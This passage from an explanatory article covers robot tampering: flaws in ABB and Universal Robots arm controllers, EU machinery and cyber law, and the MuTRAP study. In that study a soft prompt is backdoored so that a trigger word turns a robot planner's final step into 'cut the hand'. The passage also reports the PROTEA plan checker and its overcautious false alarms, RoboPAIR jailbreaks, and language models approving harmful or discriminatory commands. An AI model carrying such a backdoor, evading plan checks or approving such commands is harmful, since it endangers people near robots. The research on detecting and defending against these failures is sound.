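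The collision happened while the old system was still in force, so it supports the critics less than it seems to. The FAA had closed the airspace over the fire only temporarily, and a drone had to be online before its flight to learn of a new restriction. Blocking worked better for permanent sites such as airports, so the critics' case is stronger there. Blocking a take-off prevents a collision, whereas Remote ID mainly helps the police find the pilot afterwards. Remote ID also does not work against a group like the one behind 1001, which had already switched off DJI's own tracking signal.

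Human Rights Watch recommends measures that rely less on the drone's software. It wants manufacturers to accept reports of unlawful attacks from the public, and to require authorised retailers to respond by restricting further sales. This would reach some suppliers, but probably not a reseller two or three steps removed. It also asks manufacturers to help courts interpret flight logs, which could help identify who flew a drone in an attack if investigators recover the drone and its altered firmware still keeps a log.

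## Factory robot arms with altered settings

Changing a single number in a settings file can be enough to make a factory robot arm move wrongly, whereas the volunteers behind 1001 had to replace a drone's firmware. In 2017 researchers in Milan did this to an arm from the Swiss-Swedish company ABB. The same year, the security company IOActive altered the safety settings of arms that work beside people. Both were experiments, and neither hurt anyone. Workers had already been dying in accidents with industrial robots for decades.

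### Deaths at work

In 1979 a robot arm that retrieved parts at an American car plant struck and killed a worker, the first robot-related death in the United States. The robot kept working, and 30 minutes passed before anyone found the victim. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, counted 41 such deaths over those 26 years. Layne, who works for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), an American government research agency, searched the descriptions in a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read the matches and kept only those in which a robot had played a part.

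The robot was fixed in place in 34 of the 41 cases, and in 32 cases it was moving under its own power when it touched the victim. At least 24 of the deaths (59%) happened during maintenance. The descriptions give the type of maintenance for 17 of these, and in 12 the work was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

Maintenance is dangerous because a fence protects people only while they stay outside it. Someone who clears a jam has to reach into the space where the arm moves, and an arm that looks switched off may only be waiting for a signal. In one case Layne describes, a worker was on top of a robot at a moulding machine, looking for tools, when the machine began its next cycle. In another, someone accidentally tripped a light sensor and a robotic platform struck the victim. As far as the descriptions show, these robots followed their programs.

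Layne thinks his count is probably too low. The census had no code for robots, its early descriptions were short, and he did not search for some useful words, such as "manipulator". NIOSH researchers had earlier reported 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015, according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*, which is 20 more than Layne counted over a period two years longer. Layne excluded cases that mentioned a robot only in passing, which may explain some of the difference. The share of deaths that involved maintenance is also uncertain. It rose from 42% in the first half of the period he studied to 73% in the second, perhaps only because the descriptions became more detailed.

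The number of deaths stayed between seven and nine in each period of five or six years. Annual installations of industrial robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000 between 1993 and 2017, so the risk per robot has probably fallen, though worldwide figures are only a rough guide to how many robots American factories had.

There seems to be no newer national count of deaths. NIOSH's overview *Robotics in the Workplace* (2024, since updated) still cites Layne. Injuries are much more common than deaths. South Korea recorded 369 robot accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing, according to *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe injuries reported to the American workplace safety regulator, emphasizes finger amputations and recommends sensors that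 can detect a single hand or foot.

These counts are weak evidence of how often tampering happens. A short description of how an arm crushed someone is unlikely to include an earlier change to its settings, and investigators who don't suspect a change may not look for one.

### How correct code can move an arm wrongly

A feedback loop controls each joint of a robot arm. Many times a second, the controller measures the joint's angle, subtracts it from the target angle to get the error, and drives the motor in proportion to that error. The number that sets the proportion is called the gain.

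In a simplified loop, each step moves the joint by the gain multiplied by the error. The error that remains is then (1 − gain) times the previous one. If the joint starts 10 degrees short of its target, the gain alone decides what happens next:

| Gain | Error at start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | Movement of the joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10° | 5° | 2.5° | 1.3° | Settles quickly |
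| 0.25 | 10° | 7.5° | 5.6° | 4.2° | Lags behind |
| 1.5 | 10° | −5° | 2.5° | −1.3° | Overshoots, then settles |
| 2.5 | 10° | −15° | 22.5° | −33.8° | Swings further each time |

The code is the same in every row, so a programmer checking it would find no mistakes. A real arm has weight and its motors have limited torque. Its controller also responds to how long the error has lasted and how fast it is changing. The safe range of gains therefore differs from the one in the table, but a bad gain can still make a real arm lag, overshoot or become unstable.

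Changing the calibration can instead make the arm move to the wrong position while the controller reports that it is on target. The controller uses calibration data to correct the raw reading from a joint's sensor. If a joint is correctly positioned at 30 degrees and someone alters the correction so that the controller reads 20, the controller calculates an error of 10 degrees and drives the joint to 40. It then reads 30 and reports that the joint is on target. Unless the arm has another way to measure the angle, the control loop cannot correct this error.

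### The experiment on an ABB arm

In 2017 Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues reported in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* what an intruder could do to an ABB IRB140, a six-jointed arm that can carry 6 kilograms. The arm stood in a cage, and the installation cost about $75,000. The arm's controller was a cabinet of connected computers with a handheld touchscreen, called a teach pendant, that operators use to program and steer the arm.

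The researchers assumed that an attacker could reach the controller through the factory's network but had no password or inside knowledge. They also considered people with physical access, such as an operator or a visiting contractor who plugs a device into the cabinet. An attacker could learn a lot in advance, because ABB offered its controller software for download and second-hand arms of this model sold for $13,000 to $29,000.

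Some factories made attacks even easier by leaving their robots exposed to the internet. The team found 28 such industrial robots using two services that catalogue online devices, but for ethical reasons did not try to access them. It also sent a questionnaire to 50 robotics experts. Of the 20 who replied, about 30% had robots that were accessible from the internet, and more than half did not consider a cyberattack realistic. Most of the 20 worked in universities, and the researchers acknowledge that the sample is too small to be statistically significant.

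Flaws in the controller let the team take complete control of it over the network. The researchers then looked at what an attacker could do with the arm itself, and described five kinds of attack:

| What the attacker changes | Physical effect | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Control settings, such as gains, speed limits or the stated weight of the load | The arm leaves its path, overshoots or pushes too hard | Halved one gain, which moved the tool off its path by less than 2 mm |
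| Calibration data | A joint moves suddenly or to the wrong place | Prepared altered files but did not start the robot |
| The program for the job | The arm does the job differently, for example with small defects | Described the attack without a separate test |
| The display | People approach an arm that they believe is off | Made the pendant show the motors as off while they were on |
| The robot's actual mode | The arm switches from manual to automatic without the operator knowing | Found evidence in another ABB arm's software that this was possible |

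An error of 2 millimetres can be enough to ruin a machined part, and a worker standing nearby would probably not notice it. If the arm welds car bodies, a slightly misplaced weld could weaken the car and later injure someone outside the factory. The attacker could also keep the defect small enough to escape notice for a long time.

The evidence that altered calibration data can damage the arm is weaker, because the researchers never ran that test. Running it would have driven the joints past their physical limits and could have destroyed the robot, so they showed the files to a technician who normally operated it. The technician confirmed that the files would damage the arm. The researchers also read the code that supervises the arm's speed and position, and concluded that an intruder who controlled the main computer could bypass its checks.

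The false display is the most direct threat to workers. In automatic mode the arm runs stored programs on its own, whereas in manual mode it moves only while the operator holds down a switch on the pendant. Someone who reads "manual" and "motors off" on the display may therefore walk up to an arm that an intruder can start at any moment. An emergency stop would still work, but a person who doesn't expect the arm to move may not press it in time.

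The risk of injury from this depends on the safeguards between the person and the arm. The tested controller had a separate safety board that blocked the arm in dangerous conditions. The board was built mostly from relays and simple circuits, and users could not reprogram it. The emergency stop and the keyed switch for the operating mode were wired to it. In a well-guarded cell, opening the gate also stops the arm through a circuit of this kind, whatever the display shows. A worker would have to bypass the gate switch or climb the fence before the false display became dangerous. Layne's cases suggest that workers sometimes enter a cell while the robot still has power.

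ABB's YuMi, a two-armed robot that works without a cage, had less protection of this kind because some versions switched between manual and automatic mode in software, with no physical key. The team had no YuMi to test and based this finding on the robot's code.

ABB confirmed the flaws, patched or mitigated all of them, and published an advisory so that customers could update before the research came out. But many factories update slowly because stopping a production line is expensive (an executive at the robot maker FANUC put the potential loss at up to $20,000 a minute) and new software can bring new faults. Industrial robots also stay in use for a long time, so a flaw can remain in factories for years after the maker has fixed it.

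### Altered safety settings on collaborative arms

Collaborative robots, or cobots, are arms that share a workspace with people, often without a fence. Limits on their speed and force provide much of the protection that a fence provides elsewhere, so changing those limits can reduce that protection.

In 2017 Lucas Apa and Cesar Cerrudo of IOActive showed that an intruder could remotely alter the settings of three arms from the Danish company Universal Robots. According to Dark Reading's *How to Hack a Robot*, they combined six flaws to change the safety settings and disable emergency sensors, after which the arm swung so wildly that it could have injured someone nearby. Removing these protections endangers workers more directly than a path error of 2 millimetres.

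The two researchers had reported about 50 flaws in robots and control software from six makers. The robots included small humanoids for homes and offices. The researchers made UBTech's Alpha 2 slash a tomato with a screwdriver, and used the camera and microphone of SoftBank's NAO to spy on its surroundings. Anyone who had the maker's own tools could send movement commands to some of the robots without hacking them in the usual sense. Apa said that hardware flaws such as exposed ports could be fixed only by building a new version of the robot.

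Some makers ignored the reports, while others said they had fixed the flaws or were working on them, according to Help Net Security's *Hacked robots can be a deadly insider threat*. Rethink Robotics appeared to have fixed its flaws in February 2017, though IOActive had not tested the new version. Universal Robots said it knew of the report, monitored potential vulnerabilities and put its products through rigorous safety certification. Such certification mainly concerns accidents and component failures, so this response did little to address a finding about deliberate changes.

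Universal Robots had not patched the flaws by August 2017, seven months after IOActive reported them. A year later the American government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published an advisory, *Universal Robots Robot Controllers*, about two flaws in one version of the company's controller. IOActive had first disclosed the more severe one, which CISA rated 9.8 out of 10. The advisory lists no patch. Instead, Universal Robots told customers to keep the arm off any network unless the job required one, never to connect it directly to the internet, and to let only trusted people near the control box.

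In 2022 the company added that owners of its newer e-Series arms could set their own administrator password from software version 5.10 onwards, and urged them all to change the default. According to its statement in CVELogic's *CVE-2018-10633*, the company designed its older arms for factory networks protected by firewalls and used only by trusted machines and people. That design is reasonable for an isolated machine, but it fails once an intruder has taken over any other computer on the same network.

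In 2017, IOActive's researchers knew of no real attack on a robot. Stefano Zanero, who co-wrote the ABB study, thought criminals would be more interested in sabotaging products or demanding a ransom to let production restart. Both would pay better than injuring a worker, but an attacker who alters an arm's movements for money could still hurt someone by accident.

### Guards, separate circuits and force limits

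The oldest protection is to keep people away from moving arms. A fence does this during production, and a switch cuts the arm's power when someone opens the gate. For maintenance, Layne recommends a complete power shutdown and "lockout", in which the worker fixes a lock to the power switch so nobody can turn it back on. Lockout was meant to prevent accidents, but it also protects the worker from an intruder's commands, because a motor without power can't start. The worker still has to secure any part that could fall under its own weight.

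Programmers often need the arm to move while they stand next to it, so they can't lock out its power. Safety standards therefore limit its speed in manual mode, traditionally to 250 millimetres a second, and require an enabling switch that stops the arm when the operator lets go. Lower speed gives people more time to get away. It also makes a collision much less violent, because halving the arm's speed cuts its energy to a quarter.

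ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, limits the force and pressure that a cobot working without a fence may apply to each part of the body. If the arm traps someone against a surface, it may press on a hand or chest with up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, but on the face with only 65 newtons. For a brief knock that lets the person move away, the specification allows twice the force on most of the body, but no such contact with the face or skull.

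An arm can estimate contact force from the current in its motors or from sensors in its joints, and stop when the force gets too high. The risk also depends on the tool it carries. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes tests in which the German Aerospace Center fitted a lightweight arm with a screwdriver, a knife and a needle and drove them into animal tissue and artificial skin. Without collision detection, the tools penetrated deeply. An arm that is safe with a rubber gripper may therefore be dangerous with a blade, so the company that installs it has to assess the whole job.

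An intruder who controls the main computer may be able to change any safety limits stored there. A safety controller with its own processor and wiring can store the limits instead and cut power to the motors when the arm exceeds them. This helps only if the main computer can't change the safety controller's settings. Makers can't make the limits permanent, because the installer has to set them for each job. Requiring a physical key or a confirmation at the machine would let the installer change the limits while preventing a remote intruder from doing so.

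In 2017, Quarta and colleagues complained that robot safety standards did not explicitly consider attackers. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, added cybersecurity requirements, but only where security affects the robot's safety. Protecting a company's secret designs, for example, is outside its scope. The new edition also incorporates the guidance in ISO/TS 15066 on robots working beside people. The standard is not a law, and it does not by itself make arms installed under older editions more secure.

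### What the European machinery regulation requires

The European Union's machinery regulation will make some of these protections compulsory. Its start date is still 20 January 2027, according to Certifico's *Regulation on machinery* (2026), a consolidated text with amendments up to August 2026. The regulation and the old directive will not apply at the same time, so a maker cannot choose between them.

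The clause on protection against corruption in Annex III of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) requires safety software to be protected and changes to it to be recorded. It also requires that connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, not create a hazardous situation. The maker must identify the software and data on which safety depends, and the machine must be able to show which safety software it is running.

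A separate clause requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders that could lead to danger. After the publications of 2017, a maker of robot arms would struggle to argue that it could not foresee an intruder changing a speed limit. The machine must also keep a log of interventions and new versions of safety software for five years after each upload. This would give accident investigators some of the information missing for the deaths in Layne's study, if an intruder can't erase the log.

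These rules would probably not cover every attack on the ABB arm. The altered gain was in a configuration file, which the maker must protect only if safety depends on it. If a small change in gain only spoils the product, a maker could argue that safety doesn't depend on the file. But a much larger change to the same setting could make the arm unstable and dangerous, so the better reading is that the file needs protection.

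The regulation has special rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which roughly means behaviour shaped by what the machine has learned, or is still learning, from data. Such a machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. If its software makes safety decisions, the machine must record data about them and keep the data for a year. A maker that uses machine learning for a safety function, such as a camera system that stops an arm when it recognises a person, must have an independent body assess that function.

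The regulation does not define "self-evolving", which leaves room for dispute. If a maker trains a camera system once and then freezes it, the system's behaviour comes from machine learning but does not evolve after sale. A maker who reads the term narrowly could avoid the independent assessment for most of today's vision systems. That would be a poor result, because a frozen model can also fail to recognise a person.

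An EU law that came into force in July 2026 changed how these rules fit with the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Originally, a machine with AI in its safety system would have had to comply with both the machinery regulation and the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the amendment removes most of the AI Act's direct requirements for machinery, so a manufacturer should not need a second conformity assessment. In exchange, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the European Commission to write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the machinery regulation. How well this protects workers will depend on what the Commission writes.

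### When a software change creates a new manufacturer

Factories often adjust the arms they buy. In the survey by Quarta and colleagues, 60% of respondents had customised their robots' safety measures, and many said employees were not accountable for changes to robot programs. Some of these changes are legally risky because, under the machinery regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the duties of a manufacturer.

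A software change can count if it meets several conditions. It must happen after the machine has gone on sale or into use, and the original maker must not have foreseen or planned it. It must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. Finally, it must require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the machine's safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

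Suppose a factory buys a cobot and its engineers raise the arm's speed above the maximum the maker allows near people. The arm can now hit someone harder than the contact limits permit. To make it safe again, the factory would need something like a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the arm when a person breaks one, connected to the arm's safety system. Because the change requires this protection, it is a substantial modification, even if the factory never installs the light curtain. The factory must now assess the risks, prepare the technical documents, declare that the modified machine complies with the regulation and put the CE mark on it.

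Most changes would not count as substantial modifications. Giving the arm a new program within the maker's limits is ordinary use, and the maker's own updates are planned. Halving a gain could ruin thousands of welds, but it isn't a substantial modification if it creates no danger that calls for a new guard or a stronger structure. Private individuals who modify their own machines for their own use are also exempt.

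The rule should make factories more careful about raising limits, and it makes clear to an injured worker who was responsible for the modified machine. It does little to stop intruders. Read literally, it might make a criminal who disables a cobot's safety settings the arm's legal manufacturer, but a manufacturer's legal duties will not deter someone willing to risk killing a worker. The regulation relies on the original maker's duty to protect the software against intruders.

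That duty applies to new machines. An arm installed in 2015 can keep running without protection against corruption unless someone substantially modifies it.

### Reporting attacks under the Cyber Resilience Act

Another European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers most products with software that can connect to a device or network, including robot arms. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, but makers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026. When a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours. It must also tell affected users.

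The reporting duty covers products that were already on the market, including the old arms that the machinery regulation leaves out. It would not have applied to the flaws researchers found in 2017, because nobody was known to be exploiting them. But if an intruder used the same flaws today to change the settings of an arm in a European factory, the maker would have to report it on finding out. Over time, these reports could provide better evidence of how often such attacks happen, although a factory won't alert the maker if it mistakes an altered setting for a worn joint.

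From December 2027, makers will also have to sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and fix new flaws during a support period, normally at least five years. A new arm that accepted commands from anyone on the network, as the Universal Robots controller in CISA's advisory did, would probably not meet these requirements. Five years is short for a factory robot, though the law calls for a longer support period for products likely to be used longer.

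## A robot made to cut a model hand through its language model

An engineer who suspects that someone has altered a factory arm can compare its settings with the correct ones. Tampering is much harder to detect in a robot that gets its plans from a language model. The model's behaviour also depends on stored numbers, but there are billions of them, and nobody can say what most of them do.

In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) hid a backdoor in a robot's planner. The robot handled fruit normally until a certain word appeared in its instructions, and then it attacked a model hand with a toy knife. The team, from Binghamton University in New York State, presented the work and a defence against harmful plans at the robotics conference IROS in 2026.

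### How "cut the apple" becomes a list of steps

A planner can build its steps only from the robot's skills, such as find, grab, put on and cut, each with its own software. If someone asks the robot to bring an apple to the cutting board and cut it with a knife, the planner puts these skills in order and assigns an object to each.

Engineers used to specify by hand what each action requires and what it changes, for example that a robot must hold a knife before it can cut. A language model has learned this sort of knowledge from text, so it can plan jobs that nobody described to it in advance.

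In the Binghamton demonstration, the planner's output differed in one place when the request contained the trigger word:

| Step | Ordinary request | Request with the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the apple | Find the apple |
| 2 | Pick up the apple | Pick up the apple |
| 3 | Put the apple on the cutting board | Put the apple on the cutting board |
| 4 | Find the knife | Find the knife |
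| 5 | Grab the knife | Grab the knife |
| 6 | Cut the apple | Cut the hand |

The robot was an industrial arm with a gripper, mounted on a wheeled Segway base. An overhead camera showed it where things were. The model hand lay on the table near the cutting board. *Demo Videos of MuTRAP* also shows the same robot, with the same altered planner, carrying out a harmless plan when the trigger is absent.

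The plan's format made the attack easy to carry out. "Cut" was a legitimate skill and "hand" was an object in the scene, so the last step was as well formed as any other, and nothing between the planner and the arm rejected it.

### How the researchers planted the backdoor

A general-purpose language model contains little information about a particular robot's kitchen or the exact commands the robot accepts. A company can use a "soft prompt" to adapt the model without retraining it. The model converts each piece of text in an ordinary prompt into a list of numbers. A soft prompt consists of such numbers from the start, and training adjusts them until the model produces the right plans. The robot sends its soft prompt with every request, while the large model stays unchanged on a central server.

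The Binghamton team put the backdoor only in the soft prompt, which contains a few hundred thousand numbers. The language model on the server contained no backdoor, so anyone inspecting that model would have found nothing wrong.

Training normally reduces a single quantity, the gap between the plans that the model produces and the correct plans in the training data. The team added a second:

total error = error on ordinary requests + error on requests with a trigger

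In training, the correct answer was the normal plan for ordinary requests and the harmful plan for requests with a trigger. Training reduced errors on both kinds of request together, so the finished planner was good at household tasks and at producing the harmful plan when given a trigger. The data came from 5,000 household tasks, such as making coffee or watching television, that other researchers had written for a simulated home.

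The attacker therefore has to supply the training data or get into the tuning process. Al Nahian and colleagues assume the attacker has no access to the robot's hardware or the central model. According to Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous*, co-author Adnan Siraj Rakin thinks this is realistic because many robotics companies don't train their own models and may use one a third party has trained for kitchens or warehouses.

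This is a weak point in the supply chain, but the attacker must also get the trigger into a request once the robot is at work. The paper's main example of a trigger is "herical", a made-up word that an owner is unlikely to say by accident, so somebody has to say it to the robot, type it or trick the owner into using it. If the robot takes spoken commands, its speech recognition must also transcribe the nonsense word correctly. A supplier who wanted to cause random harm could choose a common word, but then the backdoor would probably show up in the first week of testing.

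### What the tests found

The team used seven openly available language models, from GPT2-Large, a model from 2019, to versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek with up to 8 billion weights (the numbers that training sets). It left out proprietary models because it could not get inside them. The first results, for three of the seven models, were nearly perfect from an attacker's point of view:

| Model | Harmful steps produced, first trigger | Harmful steps produced, second trigger | Ordinary requests without harmful steps |
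|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-J-6B | 99.6% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |

The success rates include partial credit, so a plan with two of the three harmful steps counted as two-thirds of a success. The rates therefore differ slightly from the share of plans that were harmful from start to finish, but the difference hardly matters when scores are this close to 100%.

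These tests also used a cruder attack than the demonstration did. The trigger replaced the whole plan with three steps (find a knife, grab it, cut a hand), whatever the user had asked for. Someone who asked a robot to turn on the television and saw it fetch a knife would have some warning. In the apple demonstration, the robot did nothing unusual until the last step, so a person would find it much harder to react in time.

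One planner could also hold several backdoors. In one test, the first trigger led to a cut hand and the second to a plan to put a cat on a stove and turn the stove on. Each worked 99.1% of the time. The team tested up to 20 triggers in a single planner, and the least reliable worked 98.1% of the time.

Without a trigger, the altered planners did about as well as clean ones. The researchers ran plans for six household tasks in the simulator, with 65 to 128 trials of each. The average success rate rose slightly after the attack for all three models, from 68.8% to 70.7% in the case of Llama-2-7B. Success rates on individual tasks changed much more. The same model's success at working on a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while its success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. A buyer with a clean version for comparison might notice these differences, but they look like the ordinary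 unevenness of a small model, and a buyer normally has only the version the supplier delivered.

### Why the backdoor is hard to find

Al Nahian and colleagues did not run any existing backdoor detector on their planners. They argue that detectors would struggle because many look for a single word unusually strongly linked to a single output, and using several triggers spreads that signal out. They also expect that another method, removing suspicious parts of a network, would damage the planner's ordinary work because a soft prompt is so small that it has little to spare. Both arguments are plausible, but they are predictions by the people who designed the attack, and a detector built for soft prompts might do better.

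A programmer can find an altered line in code, but a soft prompt, like the network that balances Figure's humanoid, consists of numbers, and no single number encodes "cut the hand". The behaviour comes from how all the prompt's numbers interact with the language model. A digital signature, such as the one DJI used on its firmware, doesn't help either if the supplier planted the backdoor, because it only proves that the file came from the supplier.

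Tests miss the backdoor when they use only ordinary requests, which don't contain the trigger. A tester could try nonsense words, but the triggers in these experiments were two word-pieces long, and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 pieces gives about 2.5 billion possible pairs.

Testers may still be able to detect the backdoors, because words that are not triggers sometimes activate them. When the researchers gave a ten-trigger planner such words, it produced the harmful plan 2.5% of the time. If every attempt had that chance independently, a tester who added 100 different nonsense words to requests would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one harmful plan. When the researchers took triggers from earlier research and filled out the list at random, the rate reached 71.6%, so a careless attacker would be easy to catch. A more careful attacker might reduce the rate below 2.5%, but a company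 that buys a planner could easily add nonsense words to its tests.

### PROTEA checks the plan instead of the model

*PROTEA* (2026), from the same team, describes a defence in which a second language model judges the robot's plan before the robot carries it out. The defence doesn't try to find the backdoor. The cause of a bad plan doesn't matter, because a backdoor, a jailbreak and an unintentional mistake can all produce the same list of steps.

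The difficulty is that harmless steps can add up to a harmful plan. In the paper's example, a robot that is supposed to serve coffee puts a container of medicine in a box early in the plan and later throws the box away. Each step is normal on its own. The team had a real robot carry out the plan to show that it was possible, and the medicine ended up in the bin.

PROTEA handles such cases by keeping track of what has changed:

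1. It removes every object that the plan doesn't use from the description of the surroundings, because a home contains far more objects than a judge needs to consider.
2. The judge receives the next action, the current state of the remaining objects and a list of the actions so far, and decides whether the action is harmful.
3. If the action passes, a language model updates the description, for example by recording that the medicine is now inside the box.
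4. The process repeats with the next action. If the judge finds one harmful, the robot stops and the planner has to make a new plan.

By the time the robot is about to throw away the box, the description therefore lists the medicine inside it.

To measure how well this works, the researchers inserted harmful behaviour of their own design into 750 harmless household plans. The harmful actions followed one another directly in the easy cases and were separated by at least five harmless actions in the hard ones. The resulting test set contains 1,438 plans, according to the project page for *PROTEA*.

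The team tried six language models as judges and compared PROTEA with a simpler method, in which the judge reads the whole plan once. For three of the judges, the paper gives full results for both methods. There are two kinds of error, missed harmful plans and false alarms:

| Judge | Harmful plans missed, single reading | Harmful plans missed, PROTEA | Alarms that were false, single reading | Alarms that were false, PROTEA |
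|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 19.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.5% | 14.4% | 3.7% | 24.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 4.5% | 5.4% | 7.1% | 31.1% |

PROTEA worked worse for these judges than a single reading, missing about as many harmful plans and raising far more false alarms. Checking one action at a time made the judges overcautious, so they flagged a robot for walking towards a bin, switching on a second light or throwing away clean towels.

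The other three judges were weaker. In a single reading, Llama 3.3 missed 21% of harmful plans, Mixtral 47% and Phi-4 49%. PROTEA helped these models substantially, including on the hard plans. It helped most when the harm was the loss of something important, such as keys or a wallet, which was the hardest type to detect. Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, calls the system "reasonably accurate", according to Popular Science.

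False alarms would be a bigger problem in a home than they appear in the table. If the test set includes all 750 of the original harmless plans, PROTEA stopped 20% to 39% of them, depending on the judge, compared with 3% to 9% for a single reading. With PROTEA, a robot given 20 harmless jobs a day would then wrongly stop four to eight times. Owners tend to switch off an alarm like that. Harmful plans would also be much rarer in real use than in the test, so nearly every alarm would be false.

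The tests also cover only six types of harm, which are fire, electrical hazards, poisoning, property damage, harm to animals and the loss of important items. None involves cutting or striking a person, though the attack became famous for cutting a model hand. The researchers inserted the harm into the plans themselves instead of using a planner with a backdoor. An explicit instruction to cut a hand is probably among the easier things to catch, because a single step reveals it. But an attacker who knows that a judge will read the plan can train the planner to produce something less obvious, like the medicine in the box.

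The judge must also be independent of the planner. In PROTEA, the judge does not receive the user's original request when it checks a step, so a trigger word in the request can't reach it directly. This protection is weaker if one supplier provides both models, because that supplier could train the judge to approve the plans the backdoor produces.

### Jailbreaks of robots

To jailbreak a model, an attacker needs only a way to send it text, not access to its training. The University of Pennsylvania's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* reports that in 2024 a method called RoboPAIR succeeded in 100% of attempts against three systems: the robot dog Unitree Go2, the wheeled robot Clearpath Jackal and Nvidia's driving model Dolphins. BadRobot, published at a conference in 2025, also attacked planners on real robots. Both results are dated, because developers have since replaced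 the models they targeted.

Defences improved soon afterwards. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that reduced the share of unsafe plans a robot carried out under jailbreak attacks from 92% to below 2.5%. Several of its developers had worked on RoboPAIR. RoboGuard uses a separate, trusted language model to turn general safety rules into specific ones for the robot's current surroundings. It then uses formal logic to check the robot's plan against those rules and changes the plan if it breaks one. The logic gives the same answer every time, unlike a judge whose answers may vary, but it can enforce only the rules that the trusted model has written.

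The 92% also shows that the planner's own training to refuse contributed little in that experiment. Jindal and colleagues found that newer models are good at recognising physical danger in written scenarios. But their tests had no attacker, according to the project page for *PROTEA*, and a model that can recognise an injury in a written test may still plan one when somebody disguises the request. In 2026, it is sensible for robot builders to assume that some jailbreaks will get through, and that the check on the plan has to work when they do.

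### Models that accept harmful tasks without an attack

Language models sometimes approve harmful robot commands without being tricked. Andrew Hundt, Rumaisa Azeem and colleagues at King's College London, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Birmingham gave popular language models ordinary requests for robot tasks, some of them harmful. Every model failed critical safety checks and approved at least one command that could cause serious harm, according to King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025). The examples in *All Popular LLMs "Unsafe for Use in General-Purpose Robots," Researchers Warn* include taking away someone's wheelchair and brandishing a knife at office workers.

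The researchers also gave the models personal information about the people around the robot, such as their gender, nationality or religion, and found that every model was prone to discriminate. This harm would be particularly hard for a plan checker to catch, because a robot that serves one guest and ignores another may not take any dangerous steps.

Hundt described one of the main failures in an interview with Shutner (2026), in *When AI-Powered Humanoid Robots Make Bad Choices*. The models responded very differently when the researchers named a bad act outright than when they asked for its individual steps. This is the same problem as the medicine in the box, except that here the user breaks up the task. A refusal that depends on words like "steal" or "threaten" is easy to avoid, even by accident, because people often tell a robot what to do without saying why.

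A model failed if it accepted at least one harmful command, so a model that accepted one in a thousand would fail just as one that accepted them all would. The main finding therefore doesn't show how often a robot would go wrong in practice. An early version of the study appeared in 2024, and current models may well refuse more. Approving a command in text is also different from carrying it out, and no robot in the study actually stole a wheelchair. The result still matters for a product that will receive millions of requests, because even a low acceptance rate would produce many harmful plans.

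Lindahl (2025) reports that Azeem thinks an AI system that directs a robot around vulnerable people should meet standards at least as high as those for a new medical device or drug. The comparison is reasonable for how much evidence a maker should have before the first sale, but it fits less well afterwards. A drug stays the same after approval, whereas a company may replace a robot's language model several times a year, and a safety test of the old model is weak evidence about the new one. Regulators would have to decide which updates need a new assessment, or makers would have to put the safety-critical parts outside the model so that they can update the model freely.

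### What a harmful plan still needs to injure someone

A written plan can't injure anyone unless several other things are in place. In the demonstration, the researchers supplied all of them except a real blade and a real person.

The robot needs a body that can carry out the plan. A robot vacuum cleaner with the same backdoor couldn't pick up a knife. Even a capable arm needs a cutting skill that works on a hand. The model hand lay still in the camera's view, but a person would pull away, and hitting a moving target takes faster perception and control than cutting an apple. Someone who is asleep or can't move easily would be in more danger.

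It also needs a person within reach, and either a tool or enough strength of its own. The arm in this experiment, a UR5e from Universal Robots, is a collaborative robot (cobot). As with other cobots, a force limit that is safe with an empty gripper may not be safe with a knife.

Finally, the attack works only if nothing independent of the planner stops the motion. A few lines of ordinary code could restrict the cutting skill to a list of foods, whatever the language model puts in the plan. A sensor could stop the arm whenever a person's hand comes near the board while the gripper holds a blade. Collision filters do something similar for the whole body. None of these measures requires anyone to understand the model's weights, and an attacker who controls only the planner can't switch them off. In *Can LLMs Make Robots Smarter* (Communications of the ACM), Hundt argues for several such layers,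 partly because a person may not press a stop button in time.

Limits on motion do not prevent every kind of harm, though. One plan in PROTEA's test set pours detergent into a glass and then empties the glass into a coffee maker. A slow, weak robot can do that with nobody else in the room, without exceeding any limit on speed or force, and the victim drinks the coffee an hour later. Preventing this requires a check on the plan, or something simpler, such as a locked cupboard that the robot can't open.

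## One flaw in every unit of Unitree robots and DJI vacuum cleaners

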